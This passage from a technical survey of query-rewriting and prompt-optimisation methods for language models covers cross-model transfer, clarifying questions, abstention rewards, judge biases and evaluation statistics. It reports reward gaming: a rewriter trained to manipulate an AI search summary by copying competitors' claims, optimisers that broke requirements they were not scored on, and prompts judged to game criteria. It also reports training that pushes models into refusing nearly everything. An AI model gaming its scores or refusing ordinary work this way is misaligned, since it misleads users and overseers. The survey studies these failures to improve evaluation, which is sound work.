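Each rewriter and each target appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a better all-round rewriter or a stronger target does not by itself raise M. M should be clearly positive if models have their own preferred phrasings, and near zero if the rewrites only make questions clearer. QueryAligner tests transfer between datasets but doesn't swap rewriters between models, so M can't be calculated from its results. It can be calculated from the grid in RLPrompt, where it averages 6.5 points over 21 pairs of models. But RLPrompt's prompts are mostly gibberish, and each is written for a whole task, so M may be much lower for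 a rewriter that produces a fluent rewrite of each query.

### Chess prompts on eight recent models

The broadest test of prompt transfer between recent models uses chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight target models. Each optimiser revised a task-level prompt that began as "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers then tested the best prompt from each of seven models on the other seven targets. They left out GPT-5.6 Luna as a source because its best prompt was the original one.

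Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the average number of puzzles solved, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. Seven of the 31 gains came from the prompt written for Jev 1.13, which helped every other model by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. The other six prompts produced 24 gains and 16 losses.

A prompt optimised for Jev, a weak chess player that solved 7.27 percent of the puzzles with the starting prompt, helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more than prompts optimised for DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek solved 14.49 percent with the starting prompt, an average of 16.28 percent with its own best optimiser, and 17.59 percent with Jev's prompt. An optimiser evidently doesn't always find the best prompt for its own target, and a prompt made for another model can do better just because the search that produced it went better.

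Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, by contrast, gained the most from its own prompts. Its score rose from 26.30 to 33.87 percent with the best optimiser, but the prompt selected from this model lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

The contents of the prompts may partly explain this. Jev picks from a list of legal moves and writes no text, so a prompt could help it only by improving its choice of move, not by correcting the format of its answer. Flash Lite gained most from optimisers that insert solved positions into the prompt, and much less from the two that mainly write instructions. Solved positions can show a model the expected format as well as good moves, but they may distract a model that already gets the format right. Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

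They also selected each prompt by its score on the 559 test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt that happened to suit those puzzles could therefore seem to transfer better than it does.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Other task-level studies also disagree. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) used transfer to check whether optimised prompts depended on the quirks of one target model. Prompts optimised on three other vision models averaged between 71.5 and 73.1 percent across eight tests when given to Qwen3.5-4B. A prompt optimised for Qwen3.5-4B by the same method reached 75.0 percent, and one optimised for it by a rival method reached 70.3. In this case, enough of the improvement transferred to beat the rival method, and optimising for the target itself added another two to three and a half points.

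*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no such benefit on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Borrowed system prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 percent on average and left about nine in ten answers unchanged. *APO-DD* (2026), a study of untangling overlapping conversations, tried prompts optimised for Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma-4-12B. One version helped Gemma in nearly every setting, but another, which had consistently helped Qwen, did worse than the starting prompt in most settings.

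Transfer may depend partly on which parts of a prompt have to carry over. Amazon's *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably, while rules about output structure and formatting specific to one provider need adjustment. Shortening a prompt can also make it less likely to work on other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples as far as possible while keeping them effective on one model. One prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none of the five other models, possibly because they needed text that Qwen did not.

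Transfer can also succeed because an instruction fits the conventions of a particular test. Sayana and colleagues found that their bracket-checking instruction improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, which they take as evidence that it captures general logic rather than quirks of the smaller model used in training. They acknowledge that they tried only one task and one family of models. The instruction also includes a rule about how the test numbers its steps, which could help any model on that test.

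Studies of transfer also differ in what they count as success. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Model Drifting" for the finding that a prompt engineered for one model often does substantially worse on another than a prompt optimised for that other model. The borrowed prompts for Qwen3.5-4B would fall short by this standard, although they beat a rival method's custom-made prompt. A developer needs this comparison to decide whether to retrain a rewriter, but can decide whether to switch it off by knowing only whether the new target does better with it than without it.

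### Using a habit in a product

A product often sends its queries to one target at a time, so a rewriter that gets more correct answers from that target helps users even if no other model would respond the same way. The BM25 rewriter, for example, is useful because it fits BM25. People similarly type keywords into a search box that they would never say to a librarian.

This holds only if the reward measures something users want, and not just a judge's bias toward longer answers. Unreadable rewrites are also a problem because neither the user nor the developer can check whether they preserve the user's question.

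The larger weakness of a rewriting habit is that it depends on the target model staying the same. The provider of a black-box model decides when to replace it, and the product's developers cannot inspect what changed. The rewriter still rewrites queries for the old model, so each update is an unplanned test of whether its habits transfer to the new one.

A rewriter's gain may survive a change of target model, particularly if it came from clearer questions or added knowledge. It may also fade because the new model does well without the rewriter, just as learned instructions for school arithmetic did little for a newer model. The rewriter then adds a model call and can still make the target miss questions it would have answered correctly. In the worst case, the rewriting hurts the new model's performance, as Flash Lite's chess prompt did with five other models.

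A rewriter's output is ordinary text that any language model can accept, so developers can try it on a new target model at once. This is not true of the personalised "soft prompts" that Zhao, Gao and colleagues discuss in *Don't Start Over*, which are lists of numbers fed to a model in place of words. Soft prompts become obsolete when the underlying model changes, and normally they must all be retrained.

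When the target model is updated, the work needed to adapt the rewriter depends on how it was trained. BPO's example pairs were made without the target, so an update doesn't make them less valid. The preference pairs that Chen and colleagues collected show which rewrites worked with one particular model. Collecting them again for the 101 medical training questions, with 100 rewrites each, would take about 10,000 new answers, plus the scoring. A rewriter trained with PPO or GRPO would need further training against the new model.

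Developers can prepare for this by staying on a dated version of the target while the provider offers one, and by keeping a set of real queries with known answers. Before switching, they can run the new version on that set with and without the rewriter, and count both the answers that rewriting makes wrong and those it corrects. If the rewriter no longer helps, they can send the original queries to the target until they have retrained the rewriter.

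## What no rewording can supply

Even a rewriter that suits its target model perfectly will leave some questions badly answered. The user may have left out a detail that the answer depends on, the target may be unable to do the task, or neither model may have learned the fact. In these cases, asking the user or admitting ignorance is often better than answering, but a reward for correct answers discourages both.

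### What users leave out

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what three junior researchers typed into a deep research agent, a program that searches the web and writes a report with citations. It covers 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after reading the answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first. The missing information included the scope, such as a period or a place, in 45 percent of these 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37 percent, and a preference about the answer in 33 percent. The sample includes only questions that the researchers reworded, so it can't show how often questions in general lack such details.

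A rewriter that sees only the query can guess these details but can't recover them. Let U be what the user wants, X the query and X′ the rewrite. The rewriter makes X′ from X, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with the user, so the three form a chain, U → X → X′. For any such chain, the data-processing inequality, which *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) states in a slightly more general form, guarantees that

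I(U; X′) ≤ I(U; X)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the rewrite can't carry more information about what the user wants than the query does. Training doesn't change this limit. It can teach the rewriter what most people mean by a phrase, which improves its guesses, but not what this particular user means.

The gains in earlier sections are consistent with the inequality, which concerns the amount of information, regardless of how easily a reader can use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The lists contain no more information than the sentences, but they are much more useful to other programs. Clearer wording can help a target model in the same way.

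### A question with two meanings

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) gives the example of someone asking when the Giants last went to the playoffs. The Giants could be New York's football team or San Francisco's baseball team. Suppose 60 percent of people who ask this mean football and 40 percent mean baseball, and the target model answers correctly 90 percent of the time once the meaning is clear.

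A rewriter that always names the football team satisfies 54 percent of users (0.6 × 0.9), and no other rewrite that commits to one team does better. The uncertainty about which team the user means is 0.97 bits (−0.6 · log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 · log₂ 0.4) both before and after the rewrite. If the system asks "Football or baseball?", the user's reply removes that uncertainty completely.

| What the system does | Users satisfied | Cost |
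|---|---|---|
| Assumes baseball | 36% | None |
| Assumes football | 54% | None |
| Answers for both teams | Up to 90% | A longer answer |
| Asks which team | Up to 90% | One extra turn for everyone |
| Assumes football and accepts corrections | Up to 90% | One extra turn for 40% of users |

Answering for both teams is a good solution here, and a rewriter could request it. But this becomes unwieldy when a query has more possible meanings, and impossible when the system has to act, for example by buying a ticket. Letting users correct the answer works only if they notice the mistake. A baseball fan couldn't tell from a year alone that the answer was about football, so the answer would have to name the team.

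A rewriter trained on single answers would never learn to ask clarifying questions. With a right-or-wrong reward, a clarifying question scores 0 because it isn't a correct answer, while assuming the user means football scores 0.54 on average.

Asking isn't always worthwhile, though. If 95 percent of users meant football, assuming so would satisfy 85.5 percent of all users, and asking everyone would raise that by only 4.5 percentage points.

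### When the rewriter has more than the query

If the rewriter also sees the user's history, H, the limit rises to I(U; X, H), the information in the query and the history together, which may be much larger. *LLM-Powered Proactive Data Systems* (2025) describes a user who has asked several questions about police misconduct in one city and then asks another without naming a place. The system could reasonably put results from that city first.

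Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested prompt rewriting on real conversations from WildChat. They looked for messages that showed a user was dissatisfied, went back to the prompt before the disappointing answer, and had a model rewrite that prompt using the conversation so far. A chatbot answered the rewritten prompt, and GPT-4o compared the new answer with the original. When GPT-4o was also the rewriter and the chatbot, the new answer won about 80 percent of the comparisons and lost 19 percent.

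These figures probably overstate what rewriting contributed. The original answers came from older ChatGPT models and had already disappointed someone, so GPT-4o might have beaten many of them without any rewrite. A fairer test would also have included GPT-4o's answers to the original prompts.

The effect of conversation history is more informative. GPT-4o's win rate was 83 percent in conversations of at least five turns and 78 percent in shorter ones. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed a larger difference, 81 against 68 percent. Longer conversations may differ in other ways, and the smallest model did slightly worse on them, but the general pattern is what we would expect if the rewriters were using what users had said earlier.

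Sarkar and four co-authors also read 100 of the rewrites. They judged that 74 strongly preserved the user's intention, 21 preserved it somewhat and 5 did worse. Most of the faithful rewrites only tidied the prompt's structure or made it more concise. Among software questions, the less faithful ones often tried to make the request more specific or spell out its goal, which meant adding things the user hadn't said. One unsuccessful rewrite assumed the user had Excel 2016. Sarkar and colleagues recommend that early in a conversation, when there is little history, a model should ask a question instead of guessing.

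Huang and colleagues measured how much a model's answers improve when the rewriter is given the missing details. A small model first picked out underspecified questions, those without a single clear meaning. It flagged between 16 and 53 percent of the questions in four well-known tests, though it matched expert labels only 77 percent of the time. Another model then rewrote the flagged questions with access to the correct answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 37.0 to 57.3 percent.

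They present this as an upper bound, and a rewriter without the answers would probably fall well short of it. For the question in their title, about the richest club "in the championship", the reference answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is English football's second division, and Manchester City doesn't play in it, so a rewriter with only the question would have had little reason to choose the meaning that fits the reference answer. Some of the gain may also come from hints in the rewrites, which shared few words with the answers but could still have revealed them.

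### Why models seldom ask

Chat models often recognise that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, up to GPT-4.1, ambiguous questions with an average of 4.3 meanings each. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When given the questions without that instruction, no model asked for clarification more than about 5 percent of the time.

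Wen and colleagues found the same behavior in newer systems. They removed details from the questions in three research tests and gave the shortened questions to three agents, one based on GPT-5.4. The agents usually answered without mentioning that anything was missing. Their reports covered less of what the full question called for, especially when the scope or the technical terms had been removed. The citations supported the claims as well as before, so a reader would see a well-sourced report on a slightly different subject.

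Stating an assumption didn't prevent the loss of quality. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports that gave no sign the agent had noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the worst gaps, so the larger loss doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm.

A model may also miss an ambiguity because it lacks the relevant facts. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has several film versions. A model with cast information for only one of them has no basis for checking which film the user means.

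Checking whether the target model's answers agree is an unreliable way to find missing details in a query. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote ten programs for each of a set of coding tasks with incomplete descriptions. Depending on the model and the test, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the tasks, so a check for disagreement would not have flagged those tasks.

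### Training a rewriter to ask

If the reward covers the whole conversation, reinforcement learning can teach a rewriter to ask questions. In *Sherlock Your Queries*, Yun, Schouten and Papadopoulos (2025) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model to identify an item by asking yes-or-no questions. The reward is the information gained from each reply, minus a penalty for long conversations. A yes-or-no reply provides the most information, one bit, when the question splits the remaining candidates in half.

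In a number-guessing game, training raised the success rate from 68 to 99 percent and cut the average number of turns from 12.4 to 7.6, close to the ideal of 6.6. The user was another language model that knew the target item's details, whereas a patient who hasn't heard of the two main types of diabetes might be unable to say which one they have.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address when to ask. Their system lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to a possible question, and estimates how good the final answer would be. It asks only if

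(expected value after the reply) − (cost of asking and replying) > (value of answering now)

In the Giants example, asking the question raises the chance of satisfying the user from 0.54 to 0.90, so it is worth asking if the burden it adds is equivalent to losing less than 0.36 of a satisfied user. If 95 percent of users mean football, that limit falls to 0.045.

In simulated cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences without any training. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, the system asked less when the user could correct its first answer, consistent with the last row of the table. The other methods tested asked more. All the users in these tests were simulated, and real people may give vaguer replies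 or overlook mistakes.

Models also have trouble judging when to stop asking questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems with a known number of missing facts. On logic problems with two facts missing, models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and across the tests they often stopped asking too soon. The paper also cites *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which found that models perform worse when instructions arrive in pieces over several turns. The 90 percent in the Giants example may therefore be too high when the conversation includes a question and a reply. A rewriter could help by combining the original query and the user's reply into one complete question.

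### The case for guessing

Many details don't need asking about, because the target model fills them in sensibly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met a requirement at least 98 percent of the time without being told about it. The figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, but only 22.9 percent for those that apply in particular situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

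These good guesses about unstated requirements are less dependable than explicit instructions. Performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much across prompts as performance on stated ones, and large drops after a model update were almost twice as common. A rewriter could protect a likely requirement from such changes by stating it. But adding every likely requirement could make the target miss something the user asked for, because accuracy in following stated requirements fell by as much as 19 percent as the list grew.

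Models can also often guess correctly when important information is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 60 to 70 percent of the cases in MediQ, a medical test, from the incomplete information it received at the start. That is a high rate for guesses, but few patients would want a doctor to decide without asking for the missing information.

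Users dislike pointless questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises two studies of search systems in which people were most satisfied after answering a useful question, but rated sessions with a poor question lower than sessions with none. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations with an AI agent. They found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5 percent of the time, and were worn out mostly by questions that weren't worth asking. A system that asks only a few useful questions is therefore unlikely to annoy users much.

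### Abilities the target lacks

No amount of information about the user helps if the target model can't do the task. If the model fails under every faithful wording of the question, a rewriter can raise its score only by adding something to the question.

Training on a query that the target model can't answer, however it is worded, is useless if every rewrite in a group fails, because GRPO then gets no training signal. It is worse if the only rewrites that succeed are those that solve part of the problem, because training then pushes the rewriter towards doing the target's work, and the rewriter's own ability limits the gains. For instance, Qi and colleagues' multilingual rewriter gained little in Swahili and Telugu, perhaps because such a small model handles those languages poorly.

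In the conversations from WildChat, the results depended heavily on which model answered the rewritten prompts. When Llama-3-8B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, its answers lost to ChatGPT's original ones 63 percent of the time. When GPT-4o answered Llama-3-8B's rewrites, the new answers won 59 percent of the time. The rewrites were evidently usable, but Llama-3-8B couldn't answer them well enough to match ChatGPT.

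It is hard to tell an impossible question from a difficult one, because a target model that occasionally succeeds can still fail with every rewrite in a group. If the model keeps failing under many wordings, it usually makes sense to try a stronger model or add a tool, such as a calculator, before doing more work on the rewriter.

### Facts that neither model has

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned it can't work it out, even if the user asks for a "date of birth" instead.

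They also show that we should expect such errors from the way models first learn from text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with no further training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but it can't teach it the dates.

Trying many wordings only adds chances for a lucky guess. If 100 rewrites each led the target model to name a random day of the year, at least one answer would be right about 24 percent of the time.

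*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) uses a stricter test of whether a model knows a fact. It samples 256 answers to a question and treats the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none is correct. The test can still be wrong, because a model with a 1 percent chance of answering correctly on each try would get all 256 wrong about 8 percent of the time. It also uses only one wording of each question, so showing that no wording works would require repeating it with several paraphrases.

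Missing facts have to come from another source, such as a search engine or an advisor trained on them. Retrieved documents can supply a fact, but they can't determine which of several facts the user wants. Wikipedia passages raised the average accuracy of Su and Cardie's models from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions, but only from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

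When neither a better wording nor a search will help, the best reply may be to decline. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else discourages declining. If the target model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p on average and declining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare models trained and tested this way to students who guess in exams because a blank answer gets no marks.

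Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c. A guess then earns p − c · (1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, a threshold that *TIAR* (2026) also derives. With c = 3, the threshold is 75 percent, which might suit medical questions better.

Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. On CRAG, a set of factual questions that came with search results, its answers divided as follows:

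| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| +1 if correct, 0 if it declines, −1 if wrong | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated declining to answer. The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the wrong answers, which most people would consider a good tradeoff.

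Rewarding a model for declining can also make it decline too often. If a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals always score above average. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can lead a model to decline nearly everything early in training. Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore makes the reward for declining higher on questions the model seldom gets right. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an expression of uncertainty the same full credit as a correct answer. Training with it led Qwen3-8B to decline 55.2 percent of one set of factual questions. A model could earn full credit by declining all of them, so this kind of reward needs to be combined with something that limits declining, such as a KL penalty.

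All these methods train the model that answers, which is impossible when the target is a black box. A rewriter could still add a line inviting the target to decline, and a penalty for wrong answers might teach it to add that line to the kinds of question the target usually gets wrong. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong would teach it to leave the line out. But the target may answer anyway, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it made up three birthdays in response to a prompt that invited it to decline.

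## How to tell a better answer from a better score

Developers usually report a rewriter's benefit as the difference between the target model's average score with and without it. That difference can be positive even when users don't benefit. The scorer may reward something irrelevant that the rewriter adds, or the score may leave out something that got worse. On a small test, the gain may also be due to chance.

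### Judges that prefer length and formatting

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge model's bias through changes that shouldn't matter. Let s(a) be the judge's score for an answer a. Let T be a change that leaves the answer's facts and logic alone, such as a few extra transitional phrases or an academic-looking citation. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[ s(T(a)) ] = E[ s(a) ]

and any consistent difference between the two sides is bias.

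*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured such biases in five models from 2024 and 2025. Each model judged pairs of answers with the same content, one of which was longer or used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so a neutral judge scores 0.

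| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it 57 percent of the time on average, so better readability doesn't explain the judges' preference. The results for length are more mixed. With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs and may be chance. Every judge correctly preferred the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time when the shorter one was a cut-off copy of it.

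Such biases may explain part of the gains of BPO and the Fudan refiner, since both rewrite prompts to ask for fuller answers. But the biases differ so much between judges that we can't correct those older results by subtracting a standard amount.

Better judging instructions help somewhat. Soumik had the judges reason step by step, score each answer on five criteria, and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differed, the pair counted as a tie. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points, but only to 69.5 percent.

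According to *BiasScope* (2026), judges also rate identical text differently when told it is a polished or improved version. Evaluators should therefore hide which answer came from the rewritten query and show the judge the user's original query, not the rewritten one.

### Rewriting snippets for an AI search summary

Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a rewriter specifically to exploit a model's preferences. The rewriter, a Gemma model with one billion parameters, rewrites search snippets (the short descriptions under links) instead of queries. In a simplified version of an AI search summary, GPT-4.1 nano reads seven to ten results for a shopping query and picks the three most relevant. The rewriter's main reward is for getting its snippet picked.

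When this was the only reward, the rewriter learned to make its snippet longer than the competing ones. Smirnov then added a reward for staying close to the original length, and training still succeeded. Training worked only when the rewriter could see the competing snippets, which suggests that the target has to rate a snippet above its competitors, regardless of how good the snippet is in isolation.

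One query was for ten-dollar Starbucks gift cards. The target never picked Walmart's snippet in seven trials, but it picked a rewrite that called the cards "perfect gifts" and offered "delivery or in-store pick-up". Walmart's snippet hadn't mentioned delivery or pick-up, but Best Buy's had, so the rewriter apparently took the offer from a competitor's snippet. In another test, Smirnov added an absurd claim to one shop's snippet, saying that its watch bands could be used to rope people. The rewriter copied the claim into a different shop's snippet, and the target picked that result too.

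These results are unsurprising because the reward had no term for truth, but they show that a higher selection rate is weak evidence of quality. The same training made no progress with GPT-5 mini as the target. Smirnov suspects that this model relies more on web addresses, which the rewriter couldn't change.

### When a higher score hides a broken requirement

Automatic checks don't favour answers with headings, as a judge can, but they miss whatever they don't measure. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the task-level optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, but did so in their own code repository instead of a public registry.

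The clearest effects were on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The starting instruction told the target, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reply with only a single JSON object (text in a fixed format that programs can read). It also told the model to keep its answer to 20 words, cite the supporting paragraphs, and say so if the paragraphs didn't contain the answer. The optimisers received only the exact-match score.

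| Measure | Token limit | Starting instruction | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact match (%) | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Net loss of valid citations (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net loss of valid citations (points) | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Replies without a readable JSON object (%) | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |

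In the planned test, with a limit of 200 tokens per reply, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points while citation validity fell by 11 to 42 points. The optimisers seemed to have improved accuracy by making citations less reliable. They also seemed to have made the target less likely to say when a question had no answer, as the share of replies to such questions that correctly said so fell from 89 percent to between 22 and 58 percent.

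Most of this damage came from the token limit. The new instructions led the target to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many replies reached 200 tokens before the object appeared. Under the scoring rule, a missing object violated every content requirement. Missing objects accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation failures. Han and Kim found this explanation only after seeing the results, then tested it by raising the limit to 1,024 tokens. Every reply now contained a readable object, citations were slightly better than with the starting instruction, and replies admitting ignorance were about as common as before.

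One real violation remained with the higher limit, as 26 to 62 percent of replies still put reasoning before the object, compared with 3 percent for the starting instruction. The prompt almost always still forbade this. A program that skips the reasoning can still use the reply, but one that accepts only the object would reject it, and the exact-match score doesn't reflect this difference.

Some of the gain in exact match may come from phrasing answers more like the reference, as with Kong and colleagues' factual questions. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35 percent to between 72 and 78 percent. But the answers to the scored questions appear in the supplied passage, so Claude Haiku 4.5 probably found far more than 35 percent of them from the start.

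Methods with similar scores can also produce different kinds of prompt. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) optimised 148 instruction-following requests one at a time, which is closer to per-query rewriting. TextGrad's prompts passed the automatic checks on 84.5 percent of the requests, and those from the paper's own method, also called PrefPO, passed on 82.4 percent. A judge model, GPT-4.1, flagged 86 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 37 percent of PrefPO's for "prompt hacking", which means gaming the criteria without satisfying them. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from a model's judgement, but the difference is too large to ignore.

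### Counting fixed and broken answers

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* tracks the individual changes behind an average by counting recoveries (wrong answers that become right), regressions (right answers that become wrong) and churn, the sum of the two. On 42 instruction-following requests, a revised prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed 12 answers and broke 2. On 393 exam questions, revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini fixed 31 and broke 23.

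McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses these counts to check whether a gain could be luck. It ignores the answers that didn't change. If the rewriter makes no difference on average, each answer that did change is equally likely to have gone either way. With b answers fixed and c broken, the test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If there were no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5 percent of the time.

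Suppose a target model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly. Adding a rewriter makes 25 wrong answers right and 15 right answers wrong, so accuracy rises from 60 to 65 percent. McNemar's test gives (25 − 15)² / 40, or 2.5, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. A common correction for small counts, which Soumik also uses, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring and lowers the result to about 2.0.

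The 5-point gain is therefore not statistically significant, though the rewriter may still work. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 11. With the same proportions, χ² would reach the 3.84 threshold at about 310 questions. If the rewriter had fixed 10 answers and broken none, the gain would also be 5 points, but χ² would be 10, well above the threshold.

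For the prompts above, the 12 fixed and 2 broken answers give 7.1, while the 31 fixed and 23 broken give only 1.2. Qi and colleagues' multilingual rewriter, with 402 fixed and 110 broken, scores about 167. Its gain is clearly not luck, but the test doesn't show where the gain came from. The 110 broken answers also still matter to the people who asked those questions.

Some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports that repeating a test of 42 requests with the same prompt changed one result, while editing the prompt changed ten. Evaluators can estimate how much results vary without any rewriting by running the original queries at least twice.

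Reusing test questions is a bigger danger. In the same study, edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to choose them and 5.2 points on new ones. On a legal test, an optimiser raised accuracy from 68.8 percent to 73.4 percent without seeing the test questions, and to 95.3 percent when it received them as feedback.

### Checks on where a gain came from

A gain may be statistically solid and still have several possible causes. Each of these checks can expose one of them:

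| Check | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same rewriter before training | It does as well as the trained one | Training added little |
| Have the rewriter answer the questions itself | It answers most of the newly fixed ones correctly | The rewriter may be solving them for the target |
| Spend the same computing on repeated answers to the original query | The target does as well without rewriting | The gain came from extra computing |
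| Use a judge that played no part in training | The gain shrinks | The rewriter learned what one judge rewards |
| Use a target that played no part in training | The gain shrinks | The rewriter may depend on one target's habits |
| Set aside rewrites that contain answers or solution steps | The gain shrinks | The rewriter supplied part of the solution |

An evaluation should compare the trained rewriter with both the original query and the untrained rewriter. An untrained rewriter can make results worse, as Kotte's did on financial questions even with random word choice switched off, so comparing only with it can exaggerate the benefit of rewriting. Savolainen and colleagues' trained rewriter beat its untrained version by much more than it beat the original instruction.

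For open-ended questions, evaluators can compare the trained rewriter with adding one fixed sentence to every query, such as "Answer in detail, with headings." If the fixed sentence raises scores as much as the rewriter does, the rewriter may have learned little beyond what judges like.

Testing the rewriter alone tells us more when we compare results question by question. Suppose rewriting fixes 40 of the target's answers, and the rewriter alone can answer 34 of those questions correctly. In those 34 cases, it may have passed its own solution to the target, even if its overall score is lower than the target's. The other six are better evidence that rewriting drew out an ability the target already had, though a rewriter can supply a useful step without reaching the right answer.

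A leakage test has to catch such steps as well as stated answers, and ReQueR's leakage penalty often doesn't. The most direct method, similar to Yang and colleagues', is to sort a sample of rewrites by what they add (wording only, a step, a fact or the answer) and report the gain for each group.

Comparing methods at equal compute matters most when the rewriter is large relative to the target. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's size. If ReQueR's 4-billion-parameter rewriter and its smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter target write the same amount, rewriting takes nearly seven times as much compute as answering. The compute used for one rewrite and one answer would be enough for seven answers to the original question. On a yes-or-no test where each answer independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority vote among seven is right 71 percent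 of the time. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this, but a rewriter should still have to beat majority voting.

Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues found in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) that the choice of prompt and the method of sampling answers depend strongly on each other. A rewriter that wins when the target model gives one answer per query may lose when the model gives seven, so the comparison should cover more than one number of answers.

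A new judge can share the old one's biases. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, strongly favored markdown. The Fudan refiner's two reward models disagreed about one of its results, which was a useful warning, but agreement would have been weaker evidence because both models could share a bias. Human ratings of a sample are safer, and removing the formatting from all answers before judging can also help. Testing on a new target model has a similar limitation, since the transfer results show that even unreadable prompts can work on several models.

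### Consistency across paraphrases

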